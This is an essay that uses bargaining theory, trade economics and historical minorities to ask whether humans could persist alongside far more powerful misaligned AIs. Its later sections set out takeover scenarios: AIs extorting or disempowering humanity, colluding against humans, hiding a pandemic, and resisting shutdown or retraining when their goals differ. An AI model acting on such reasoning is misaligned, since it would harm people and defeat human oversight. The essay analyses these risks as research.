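# How a minority with divergent values can persist under a far more powerful majority

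## The simple prediction and the assumptions behind it

A majority here means the group with much more power, and a minority the group with much less, whatever their numbers. The two often want different things. A small sect, a minor state beside a great one or a single eccentric citizen could not stop a determined majority from seizing what they own. Many such minorities have lost their land, their freedom or their lives, but others have kept all three for centuries beside neighbours who could overwhelm them. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have offered several explanations: force consumes resources, trade is profitable, members of the strong group fear being next, laws and moral norms restrain people, and groups with different values can bargain. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask how humans could persist if they come to live among AI systems much stronger than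 they are.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett gave a simple version of the puzzle in an August 2024 comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). Carlsmith, a philosopher, had asked whether a future run by many powerful agents would be any better for someone whose exact values none of them held. Barnett answered with the example of an entirely selfish person, Group A, and the rest of the world, Group B. Their values are very different and would remain so however much they reflected. B is also millions or billions of times more powerful than A and could easily take everything A has. Yet B usually leaves A some autonomy and a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and A does fairly well by A's own standards. Barnett credited "laws, moral norms, and respect for one's fellow human". His primary hope for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that its makers did not intend,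 was that the same thing would happen, and that even AIs collectively millions of times stronger than humanity might leave humans alone with enough to live well.

### The prediction as an argument

Barnett called the analysis that predicts a takeover naive, but it is a serious argument with serious defenders. The simple prediction says that a far stronger group will take over and pursue its own values without regard to the weaker one. It rests on four assumptions:

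1. *Cheapness.* Taking costs the majority almost nothing.
2. *Gain.* The majority gets more of what it wants by taking than by leaving the minority in place.
3. *Unity.* The majority acts as one agent.
4. *Indifference.* Nothing in the majority's values or rules counts in the minority's favour.

Let *g* be what the majority could gain by using the minority's holdings, *t* what it would forgo by taking them (future trade, for instance), *c* the cost of taking them, and *m* the weight its values and rules give to leaving the minority alone. A majority that acts as one agent takes the holdings when *g* > *t* + *c* + *m*. The cheapness assumption is that *c* is near zero, the gain assumption is that *g* is larger than *t*, and the indifference assumption is that *m* is zero. The unity assumption is that a single agent makes this comparison and acts on it. Because the minority owns little, *g*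 is also small, so *c* may exceed *g* even if it is trivial compared with the majority's total wealth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone, defends the prediction on this point. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) replies to people who expect AIs to ignore Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the Sun in energy collectors would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky likens the request to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay unless he wants to. In the notation above, *g* is tiny but positive, and if everything on the other side is zero, the minority loses everything. One reader objected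 that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which people grant more readily than a gift. That is a fair point about people, but it helps against an AI only if the AI gives some weight to prior possession, in which case the AI is not indifferent.

A separate dispute concerns the size of *g*. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that burning Earth's plant and animal matter for fuel would slightly speed an AI's early growth, letting its probes reach galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that such gains are negligible, and argued that even a tiny preference for human survival, or for human death, would outweigh them. Yudkowsky and Christiano can therefore agree that an AI would give up extremely little by sparing humanity and still disagree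 about the outcome, because they disagree about whether *m* is exactly zero.

Proposed explanations of the minority's persistence differ in which assumption they deny. Explanations based on the losses from fighting deny that the majority can take what the minority has with little loss to itself. Trade and compromise are reasons to doubt that the majority would gain by taking. A robbed or dead partner has nothing more to sell, and in a compromise between value systems the majority gives up something it cares little about for something it wants more. Fear within the majority undermines the assumption that it acts as one, since each of its roughly eight billion people is a minority of one relative to the rest. Moral norms and respect contradict the assumption that the majority is indifferent to the minority. A legal explanation may deny different assumptions depending on how the law works. Penalties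 increase the losses from taking, a shared rule can affect unity by changing which coalitions form within the majority, and officials who obey the rule for its own sake are not indifferent.

Even if the powerful side stays indifferent to the weaker one, dropping one other assumption can change the outcome a great deal, as an economic model shows. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can buy or steal it. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys. If they cannot punish it but can flee to a rival AI, the local AI takes less so that they stay. If they have nowhere to flee, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, since it expects to take part of next year's output too. The worst outcome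 requires a short-sighted AI and humans with no credible sanctions and no exit. Thompson concludes that power plus misalignment does not by itself imply doom. This conclusion depends heavily on humans making something that the AI wants and cannot get more cheaply without them.

### Power, polarity and value fragility

Power is effective control over what happens in some domain, including what other people in it may do and own. Feudal lords had power over their serfs, so they count as the majority here even though the serfs outnumbered them. Headcount matters where rules give larger groups more control. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that, under democratic principles, fast-multiplying populations of computer-based minds would gain control over taxation, transfer payments and property law.

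Two parties have divergent values if they would still rank outcomes differently after learning the facts and thinking them through. A villager who opposes a dam because he holds the river sacred has different values from the builders. If he opposes it only because he wrongly believes it will burst, he disagrees with them about engineering.

A world is unipolar when one agent or united bloc runs it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world dictatorship would be one example. In a multipolar world, several agents with different aims hold power, as rival states do today. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar AI scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

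Minorities could be safe in a unipolar world as well as a multipolar one. A democratic world republic would count as a singleton, and Bostrom stresses that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. Laws, norms and respect could protect A there just as well. Barnett leans towards the view that minorities are safe in multipolar worlds and doomed in unipolar ones when he explains A's safety by saying that the real world is multipolar "in an important respect". Multipolarity does give A a way out if the order turns bad, because with several states some people can emigrate and a neighbour may intervene.

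Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for one set of values is nearly worthless when judged by a slightly different set. Yudkowsky's example, in *Value is Fragile* (2009), is a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Carlsmith generalises the claim to any two agents with slightly different values. He acknowledges that its only support is some vivid examples and an abstract argument that two measures which agree over a familiar range of options can diverge when someone searches a far larger range for the extreme. He thinks neither is enough to say when the claim holds.

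The simple prediction of a takeover doesn't depend on value fragility. Carlsmith points out that an AI that expected a human-run world to deliver 99% of what it wanted might still take over for the last 1% if the takeover was easy enough. Fragility affects how bad the result is for the losing side. It also makes a risky takeover more tempting, because an AI that wants paperclips would find a world full of flourishing humans about as worthless as humans would find a world full of paperclips. Group A avoids this problem, even though B's values are no more congenial to it, because A can run a small part of the world by its own values.

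### What a minority can keep

"Persistence" covers at least four things: life, autonomy (running one's own affairs), resources, and distinct values that the group can hold and pass on. A minority can keep some of these and lose the rest. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) considers an AI that cares very slightly about human survival. It might boil the oceans as its industry expands but keep people alive in a shelter, where they would survive without the Earth they had lived on. Greenblatt also counts a person as dead if the AI rewires their brain to approve of it, because their values are gone even though their body has survived. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay discussed a future in which humans live as pets, comfortable but without any say. The British royal family, which Shulman and Bostrom include among the minorities that society protects at some expense, has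 kept great wealth long after losing the power to govern.

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. By his definition of takeover, the AIs hold effectively all power even in the cases where everyone lives. He expects that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as computer emulations might take about a trillionth. A majority with a very weak motive to spare a minority might therefore keep the minority alive but not preserve its home.

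### What one billionth is worth

Whether a small remnant is a good outcome depends on the values of whoever receives it. A small amount of resources nearly satisfies satiable values, such as wanting a long, healthy life among friends. With resource-hungry values, such as wanting as many happy beings or as many paperclips as possible, each additional unit of resources counts as much as the one before.

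The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, so one billionth of the total is about four galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, that is 400 billion stars, or nearly fifty for every person now alive. Suppose a satiable group's satisfaction is *x*/(*x* + *k*), where *x* is what it owns and *k* is the amount that satisfies it halfway, here a single star with its planets. With four galaxies, the group is within three parts in a trillion of complete satisfaction. A resource-hungry group with the same four galaxies gets only one billionth of what it could have had.

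The same contrast applies to the majority that gives up the galaxies. If its values are satiable, it will hardly notice. If they are resource-hungry, it loses four galaxies' worth of whatever it wants, which is a negligible share of its wealth but a very large amount in absolute terms. Many human values seem to lie in between. A standard model for them is logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same benefit. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses this model to argue that growth weakens the motive to grab resources. For example, a group that owns one unit and expects the total stock to reach a thousand would value half of that stock at ln 500, about 6.2, and nine-tenths at ln 900, about 6.8. The larger share is worth only about a tenth more, and fighting over it could put the whole gain at risk.

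Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea to humans and digital minds. They consider a future in which 99.99% of all resources go to digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently, and 0.01% go to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. An ordinary human, they suggest, might find it more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01% of such a future would still be vast wealth. A critic complains in *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"* that the paper never spells out the argument for the 90% figure. The argument presumably rests on diminishing returns, but the critic points out that Bostrom had earlier suggested that future humans might discover new and very resource-intensive ways of living well. In that case, human values would take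 more resources to satisfy than they appear to today.

### What the lone person has in common with everyone else

Barnett's selfish person differs from the rest of the world mainly in power and aims. That person belongs to the same species as everyone in Group B and can appeal to the same courts, and most people in B would think it wrong to rob them. Because all of these protections are present at once, we cannot tell from the case which of them keeps the person safe. This leaves a gap in the argument for hope about AI. Humans and AIs might one day share a legal order, but they will not share a species, and whether AIs would count humans as members of their moral community is the question in dispute.

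The weak seem to fare worse when some of the protections are missing. Commenting on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024), one reader objected that the usual argument for violent AI takeover "proves too much", since he shares his values with almost nobody and the rest of the world has not disempowered him. Another replied that the Neanderthals went extinct, largely because of modern humans. Animals belong to other species and lack most of the protection of human law, and Shulman and Bostrom describe their treatment as full of horrific abuses. Extending that law to them might not help much. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs when nobody could confirm a sale without the dogs being cheated out of everything.

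Neanderthals and animals differ from Barnett's lone citizen in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. Yudkowsky's historical example is a closer comparison. Europeans took Native Americans' land even though the two groups belonged to the same species and could trade with each other. But they had no common court, and many of the Europeans did not regard Native Americans as their moral equals, so the example doesn't show whether law or moral standing would have protected them.

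## The cost of fighting and the bargains it makes possible

Two groups that share no court and feel no moral regard for each other still have one reason not to fight, because fighting destroys lives and goods and takes up time. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) builds a theory of war on this fact. Both sides know beforehand that a war will bring losses, so they would do better to agree at once on roughly the division it would produce. To explain a war between rational opponents, one must therefore explain what kept them from making that bargain. The same reasoning gives a figure for how much a purely self-interested majority would leave to a weak minority.

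### The bargaining range

Suppose that the majority B and the minority A dispute a river valley worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. B wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c_B* and *c_A*, both as fractions of the valley's value. War is then worth *p* − *c_B* to B and 1 − *p* − *c_A* to A. If they settle and A keeps a share *x*, B has 1 − *x*. Both prefer the settlement when

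1 − *p* − *c_A* < *x* < 1 − *p* + *c_B*

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c_A* + *c_B*, so it exists whenever fighting is costly to either side, however lopsided the odds. If B would win 99% of the time, and fighting would cost B 0.02 and A 0.005, then war is worth 0.97 to B and 0.005 to A. Both would do better with any settlement that leaves A between 0.005 and 0.03 of the valley than with war.

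The result holds whatever the two groups want the valley for, but it requires that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles, and that the two can divide the prize finely. The last condition looks doubtful when values diverge, since half a holy site may be worthless to both. Fearon replies that people can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even if nobody can divide the site, the two groups could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting. The obstacle is that the loser may refuse to honour the draw, and a majority that lost would be well placed to refuse.

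### How much the majority has to leave

In the example, A might keep 0.5% of the valley or 3%, and both sides would prefer either to war. A's share depends on who can make the final offer. Fearon models a state that takes what it wants and leaves the other side to choose between war and acquiescence. If that state knows the other side's chances and costs, it takes everything except the amount that makes acquiescence just worthwhile. B would leave A 0.5%, because A would fight if left with less and B gains nothing by giving more. If A could make the final offer, it could hold out for almost 3%. A much stronger group can usually act first and dare the other to respond, so a minority should expect to end up near the bottom of the range.

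The range also moves as B gets stronger. The table keeps A's cost of fighting at 0.005.

| B's chance of winning | B's cost of fighting | Least that A would accept | Most that B would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0003 |

In the lower two rows, A would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win, so it would give up everything without a fight. Once *p* is effectively 1, B will leave A at most *c_B*, the cost of taking. This is the inequality behind the simple prediction, with trade and moral regard set to zero. As *c_B* approaches zero, so does the concession, but there is still no war because the minority gives in. A people can avoid war by handing over its land under threat, so the theorem explains peace better than it explains how a minority persists.

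Because costs are measured as fractions of the prize's value, poverty can protect a minority. Fearon notes that when two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs are high in this sense even if a war would do little damage. If a mountain valley is worth 10 million and conquering it would cost 12 million, *c_B* is 1.2, and B would rather leave A the whole valley than fight for it. If prospectors then find a billion's worth of ore there, *c_B* falls to about 0.012, even though A's defences have not changed.

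Who bears the costs of a war also matters. Fearon treats each side as a single actor and sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, though he thinks these cases are very important in practice. A governor who will own the mine and will not have to fight for it faces almost no cost, however much the war costs the rest of the majority.

### Misjudged strength

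Two groups can miss a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon imagines two people who can either split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each expects an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, and many splits would leave both better off. If each is certain of winning, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split satisfies both. Rational opponents who shared everything they knew would not both be certain of winning. Fearon therefore attributes wars that start this way to private information and each side's reasons to hide it or lie about it.

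A strong majority may gamble on the minority's weakness. Suppose B does not know whether A has a 1% chance of winning or a 10% chance because it has hidden weapons. With the same costs as before, an offer of 0.005 satisfies A only if it is weak, while an offer of 0.095 satisfies it in either case. If B thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 0.9375 to B on average and the high offer 0.905, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 50% chance of war. B would make the high offer only if it thought A was at least 78% likely to have the weapons.

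The minority cannot convince the majority of its strength by announcing it, since a weak minority would make the same announcement. Fearon shows that when a claim has no consequences of its own, the majority will generally make the same demand whatever the minority says. To persuade the majority, the minority has to do something that a weaker or less determined group would not. Fearon uses this to explain why a small state or group may choose to fight a war it expects to lose. He gives Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia as examples of groups that could gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

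A group sometimes cannot prove its strength without revealing information that would weaken it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff estimated a 50 percent chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japanese forces, but explaining to Russia how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

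Accepting an offer can also reveal weakness. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, models a government that makes offers to a rebel group and cannot promise not to lower them later. Rebels who accept a modest offer show that they are weak, and the government can then offer less. Weak rebels therefore have a reason to keep fighting as if they were strong.

### Promises the majority cannot make

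Private information is a poor explanation for wars that go on for decades. Powell notes that 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years, and after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength quite well. Powell and Fearon point to a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

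Suppose a minority has a 0.3 chance of defeating the majority this year and almost none from next year on, perhaps because the majority is building a modern army. The disputed land yields a prize worth 1 every year. Whoever wins a war takes all the remaining prizes, and the minority loses 0.1 by fighting, whether it wins or not. From next year the majority will be able to take everything without losing anything, so the minority can count only on what it receives this year.

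With two years left, fighting is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the minority. The majority can prevent a fight by offering half of this year's prize, even though the minority will get nothing next year. With ten years left, fighting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 2.9. The majority can offer at most all of this year's prize, which is worth 1, so the minority fights. Fighting is worth 0.8 with three years left and 1.1 with four, so the majority can prevent a fight only when three or fewer years remain.

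A better deal exists in the ten-year case. If the majority gave the minority 0.3 a year for ten years, the minority would have 3 rather than 2.9. The majority would keep 7, which is what it can expect from a war before subtracting its own losses. The majority might sincerely want this deal, but from the second year on it could stop giving, and the minority could do nothing about it. The minority therefore goes to war, despite a 70% chance of losing everything.

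Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. War follows when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than a peaceful settlement would save. In the ten-year example, the majority can secure at most 7 by force this year and 9 next year, and that increase is much larger than what peace would save. But if seizing everything next year would cost the majority 0.2, it could credibly leave the minority up to 0.2 in later years. Its best offer would then rise from 1 to 1.2, which is enough to keep the peace with four years left but not with five.

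Fearon argues that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. The minority in this example could fight for the same reason, even if it does not expect an attack.

Elections in new democracies can create the same problem. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements* describes a majority party that is cooperative before the vote and turns repressive once it controls the army and police. A minority that foresees this may start a civil war or try to secede before it happens. The majority would like to prevent war or secession by committing to limits on its own power, and a constitution is one way to try.

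Promises of regional autonomy face a similar difficulty. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?*, found that wars between a peripheral ethnic minority and state-backed settlers from the dominant group tend to be very long. In the paper's model, a government weakened by a crisis is willing to grant the region autonomy, but the rebels know that the government will recover and could then take it back. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, which analyses ethnic groups around the world, finds that governments share power strategically, in anticipation of conflict. This fits the bargaining model and suggests that a group that poses no threat is unlikely to be offered power for this reason.

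Surprise attacks can make even an immediate division unsafe. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. In the model, no peaceful division is safe when striking first changes the odds by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. In the river valley those costs total 0.025. If B wins 99.9% of the time when it strikes first and 97% when A does, the difference is 0.029, so no division is safe. B's overwhelming strength makes this worse because it keeps the combined costs low, so even a small advantage from striking first can exceed them.

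Powell shows that even when deterrence works, a state may choose war if guarding against an opponent indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. If watching an armed minority costs the majority 0.01 a year and destroying it would cost 0.15, watching it for more than fifteen years would cost more than the war. The minority could disarm to remove the threat, but then only the majority's promise would protect it.

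### Why the weaker side sometimes gains by fighting harder

So far the odds of winning have been fixed, but groups also choose how much to invest in fighting. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position, because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. He offers this as an explanation for political redistribution from rich to poor, among other things.

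In the model, which Heley (2022) has reproduced in code, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Production creates a joint income, and fighting determines how the two sides divide it. In the simplest version, the joint income is the sum of what both sides produce, and each side's share of it equals its share of the total fighting effort. Suppose one side has 60 units of resources and the other has 40. Each does best by putting 25 into fighting. Together they produce 50 and split it evenly, so the poorer side gets 50% of the income with 40% of the resources. Moving a unit from production to fighting reduces the joint income by the same amount whichever side does it. The richer side's extra resources therefore give it no reason to fight more, and the poorer side puts a much larger part of its resources into fighting.

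Under the same formula, a minority with 1 unit of resources against the majority's 99 puts everything into fighting, the majority puts in 9, and the minority collects a tenth of a joint income of 90. Few real minorities do so well. The formula's weak assumption is that a tenth of the fighting effort wins a tenth of the income. In many conflicts, a modest advantage wins nearly everything. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one once conflict is decisive enough. If shares depend on the fourth power of effort, for example, the minority ends up with less than 0.9% of the income, although it started with 1% of the resources.

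The paradox is also limited by the model's assumption that the two sides fight over income and each keeps its own resources whatever happens. A majority that could seize the minority's land or kill its members would face a different contest. The weaker side also does not always fight harder. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) analyses a related model in which victory depends on the difference between the resources the two sides deploy. Depending on the conditions, the outcome is peace, submission, insurgency or war.

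### Bargaining with much stronger AIs

Barnett has applied Fearon's argument to AI. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, to AIs that have their own goals but are still too weak to take over the world, so that they can pursue those goals openly. As in Thompson's paperclip example, an AI of roughly human ability would gain little from theft or violence as long as humans could imprison it or switch it off. A critic replied that competent agents with different preferences will always look for ways to deceive and exploit each other. Barnett answered, citing Fearon, that rational agents go to war because bargaining fails, and that a difference in values is not enough to cause war.

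That is a fair reading of Fearon, but the critic objects to the terms of the bargain. AIs that did not care about humans could agree among themselves to take everything humans own. Humans could then offer a settlement to avoid war, which would amount to paying extortion. As war became less damaging and less risky for the AIs, the terms would get worse for humans. Eventually the AIs might offer humans a painless death in return for not resisting, and both sides would still prefer this to a fight. In the river valley example, this happens when *p* reaches 1 and *c_B* reaches zero, and A would accept less than nothing because resistance would only add to its suffering.

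The critic also imagines an AI that would profit from a pandemic and could start one in secret. It could not threaten people openly without exposing itself, so no bargain would be possible. If people did pay, the same AI or another could make a far larger demand five minutes later. The payment fails because, as with the majority's promise of 0.3 a year, nothing holds the stronger side to the deal afterwards.

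Barnett replied that as a group becomes easier to harm, harming it also becomes less important. Hunter-gatherers today are almost never an obstacle to anyone else's plans, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them. This is a good answer to the fear that AIs would attack humans as rivals, but a weaker answer to the fear that AIs would want what humans own. Land and sunlight keep their value to an AI that can use them, even after their owners have lost all influence, and taking them could keep getting easier.

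A further difficulty is that the balance of power changes over time. Like the majority in the ten-year example, AIs that are weaker than humans now but expect to become stronger cannot credibly promise to be generous later. Humans who expected this shift would have a reason to act while they still could. States may have a similar reason to attack each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build superintelligence, and concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. Barnett's proposal would bring AIs under law while they are weak, but this would protect humans later only if the law still held once the AIs were strong.

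Barnett expects AIs to create so much new wealth that, even under extortion, humans would be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, and thinks humans could still secure a comfortable retirement. A tiny share of a vastly richer world could pay for that. But in the bargaining model, a majority that is sure to win and loses nothing by fighting has no reason to leave the minority any share at all.

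## Trade with the minority, and what happens when it has nothing to sell

A majority that is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting may still do better by leaving the minority alive and at work. Conquest gives the majority whatever the minority has already produced, but the majority may lose most of what the minority would have produced later if the conquest kills the producers, drives them away or leaves them no reason to work. This lost output is part of *t* in the inequality *g* > *t* + *c* + *m*, and it can prevent a seizure even when *c* and *m* are both zero.

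### One seizure or a stream of taxes

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson used two kinds of bandit to explain why a selfish autocrat might let his subjects prosper. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit controls a territory and takes only part of its output every year, because if he took so much that people stopped producing, he would lose future income.

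Suppose a minority grows 100 sacks of grain a year. The majority can tax 40 sacks every year, starting now, and the minority will keep growing 100. Or it can seize all 100 sacks now. The minority will then expect to be robbed again and grow only 20 sacks a year, which the majority will also take. If the majority discounts the future at 10% a year, the taxes are worth 440 sacks today and the robbery is worth 300.

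Thompson gives the general condition in the model of a superintelligence that wants zinc. Let *S* be the first seizure, *T* the yearly tax, *s* the yearly takings after a seizure, and *δ* the present value of one unit received next year. The stronger side prefers taxes when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

In the grain example, *δ* must be at least 0.75, which means a discount rate of no more than a third a year. A ruler who expects to lose power soon might discount the future at 50% a year. For him the taxes are worth 120 sacks and the robbery 140, so he robs. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient. Some safety researchers have proposed building short-sighted AIs because they would have less reason to seek power, but Thompson warns that this could backfire by removing the AIs' reason to tax people rather than rob them.

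The majority's patience helps the minority only if the minority's property would yield less without its owners than the tax would bring in. If settlers from the majority could grow 60 sacks a year on the same land, seizing it would be worth 700 sacks, and a more patient majority would have even more reason to seize it. Thompson rules this out by assuming that *s* is smaller than *T*. That is reasonable when the strong side wants people's work, but not when it wants their land. European settlers who could farm Native American land themselves had little to lose by removing the people who lived there.

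Even where the condition holds, the minority may keep little besides its life. Thompson points out that the same reasoning applies to a slave owner, who would feed, heal and educate slaves as far as this raised their output. A ruler might go further and accept a fixed tax schedule or a cap on what it takes, so that people invest more. The ruler would gain if the extra output was worth more than the freedom to take more, but its subjects might not believe the promise because of the commitment problem.

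### What comparative advantage guarantees

A group that is worse than its neighbours at every task can still have something to sell them because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending their time or resources on it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charges $300. Alice would give up $500 of legal work by doing the return herself, so she is $200 better off hiring Betty.

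Alice will pay at most what her own time on the job would be worth. Suppose she becomes a hundred times faster at tax returns but earns the same from legal work. Her own return now takes 18 seconds, which are worth $5, so Betty can charge no more than $5 for an hour's work. If Betty has nothing better to do, both of them still gain from the trade, but Betty can't live on it. If Alice's legal work also became a hundred times more valuable, the limit would return to $500. Betty's income therefore depends on which of Alice's skills improves faster, and the theory of comparative advantage does not predict that.

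The theory also assumes that both sides keep what they own. Suppose that Betty saves Alice $200 a year and lives in a house that Alice could rent out for $20,000 a year. If nothing else stops Alice from taking the house, losing the $200 won't stop her either. Trade protects a weaker partner from a self-interested stronger one only when the stronger one gains more from trading than it could from taking the weaker one's property.

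### Ports and moneylenders

Many trading minorities, including the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe, have suffered violence and expropriation. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) uses a model of two groups, locals and nonlocals, to explain why trade protects some minorities and not others. The nonlocals have contacts elsewhere and can leave more easily. If the two groups sell the same things, a strong local who attacks a nonlocal can take his property and drive out a competitor. If their goods complement each other, driving the nonlocals out makes the goods only they supply scarcer and more expensive. Being able to leave therefore protects nonlocals when their goods complement those of the locals, but endangers them when the two groups compete.

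Jha argues that the protection lasts only if the locals cannot copy or seize what makes the minority useful, and the two groups have a peaceful way to share the gains. Muslims in India's medieval ports met these conditions. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, pilgrimages such as the Hajj coordinated the markets of the Indian Ocean, which gave Muslims an advantage that Hindus could not copy or seize. Muslims could enter the trade fairly easily, and competition among them passed some of the profit on to Hindus.

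Jha combined medieval travellers' accounts, a sixteenth-century Mughal census and colonial records to compare these ports with otherwise similar towns. Between 1850 and 1950, the medieval ports were one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots and about 25 percentage points less likely to have any religious riot. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still half as prone to riots as other towns. The medieval ports had fewer riots even though they were poorer and more ethnically mixed than similar towns, and poverty and ethnic mixing are common explanations of such violence.

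Muslim traders might have settled in towns that were already tolerant. To test this, Jha looked at natural harbours, which attracted medieval ships because they gave shelter from storms. Towns that became ports because they had such a harbour show a similar reduction in violence. So do medieval ports that later silted up and lost their shipping, while modern overseas ports do not. Medieval trade over land, in which Hindus could build networks of their own, was not associated with less violence. In inland towns where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen had competed for the same patrons, a history of skilled crafts was associated with more violence.

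Europeans had broken the Muslim traders' dominance at sea some two centuries before 1850, so fear of losing that trade cannot have directly restrained rioters after that date. Jha argues that the trade had given rise to organisations, norms and occupations that kept Hindus and Muslims useful to each other after it declined. The study is therefore better evidence about the institutions that trade can leave behind than about whether profit deters violence. Muslim rulers also governed many of these towns, so Muslims were not always the weaker group. Ports with a century less of Muslim rule were eight percentage points less likely to have a riot between 1850 and 1950. Jha takes this as a sign that local tolerance developed further where Muslims could rely less on the state.

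Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, study what happened when Jews in Germany lost their advantage as moneylenders, using data on more than 1,000 cities over 600 years. Jews had this advantage because the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest and because Jews were more literate than their neighbours. They lost it in the regions that became Protestant after the Reformation began in 1517. Persecutions of Jews and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, and the change was greater in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders.

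Hostile Protestant preaching could explain a general difference between the regions, but it is less clear why preaching alone would have had a larger effect in the moneylending cities. People there may have been more receptive to sermons against usury. Becker and Pascali think that competition with Christian lenders increased anti-Semitism. But Jews were not safe in Catholic cities either. Some of these cities massacred their Jews during the Black Death, when the ban on usury was still in force and Christians still needed Jewish lenders.

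In both countries, minorities were safer where their services complemented the majority's and were hard to replace. The difference between the two trades may also matter, because a debtor could escape a debt by killing or expelling the lender, while a mob could not loot a network of pilgrims and merchants that stretched to Arabia.

### Contracts between humans and AIs

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, hope to make humans and AIs useful to each other in a similar way. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Their argument concerns moderately powerful AIs, which humans cannot reliably control but which could not be sure of defeating humanity. Under present law, such an AI would be its owner's property. A company would want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differed from its own, and the AI would have reason to resist.

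In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side can either attack the other, by trying to disempower it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side ignores it, it gets 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on assuming that a successful attacker gains a great deal and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would lead to different games.

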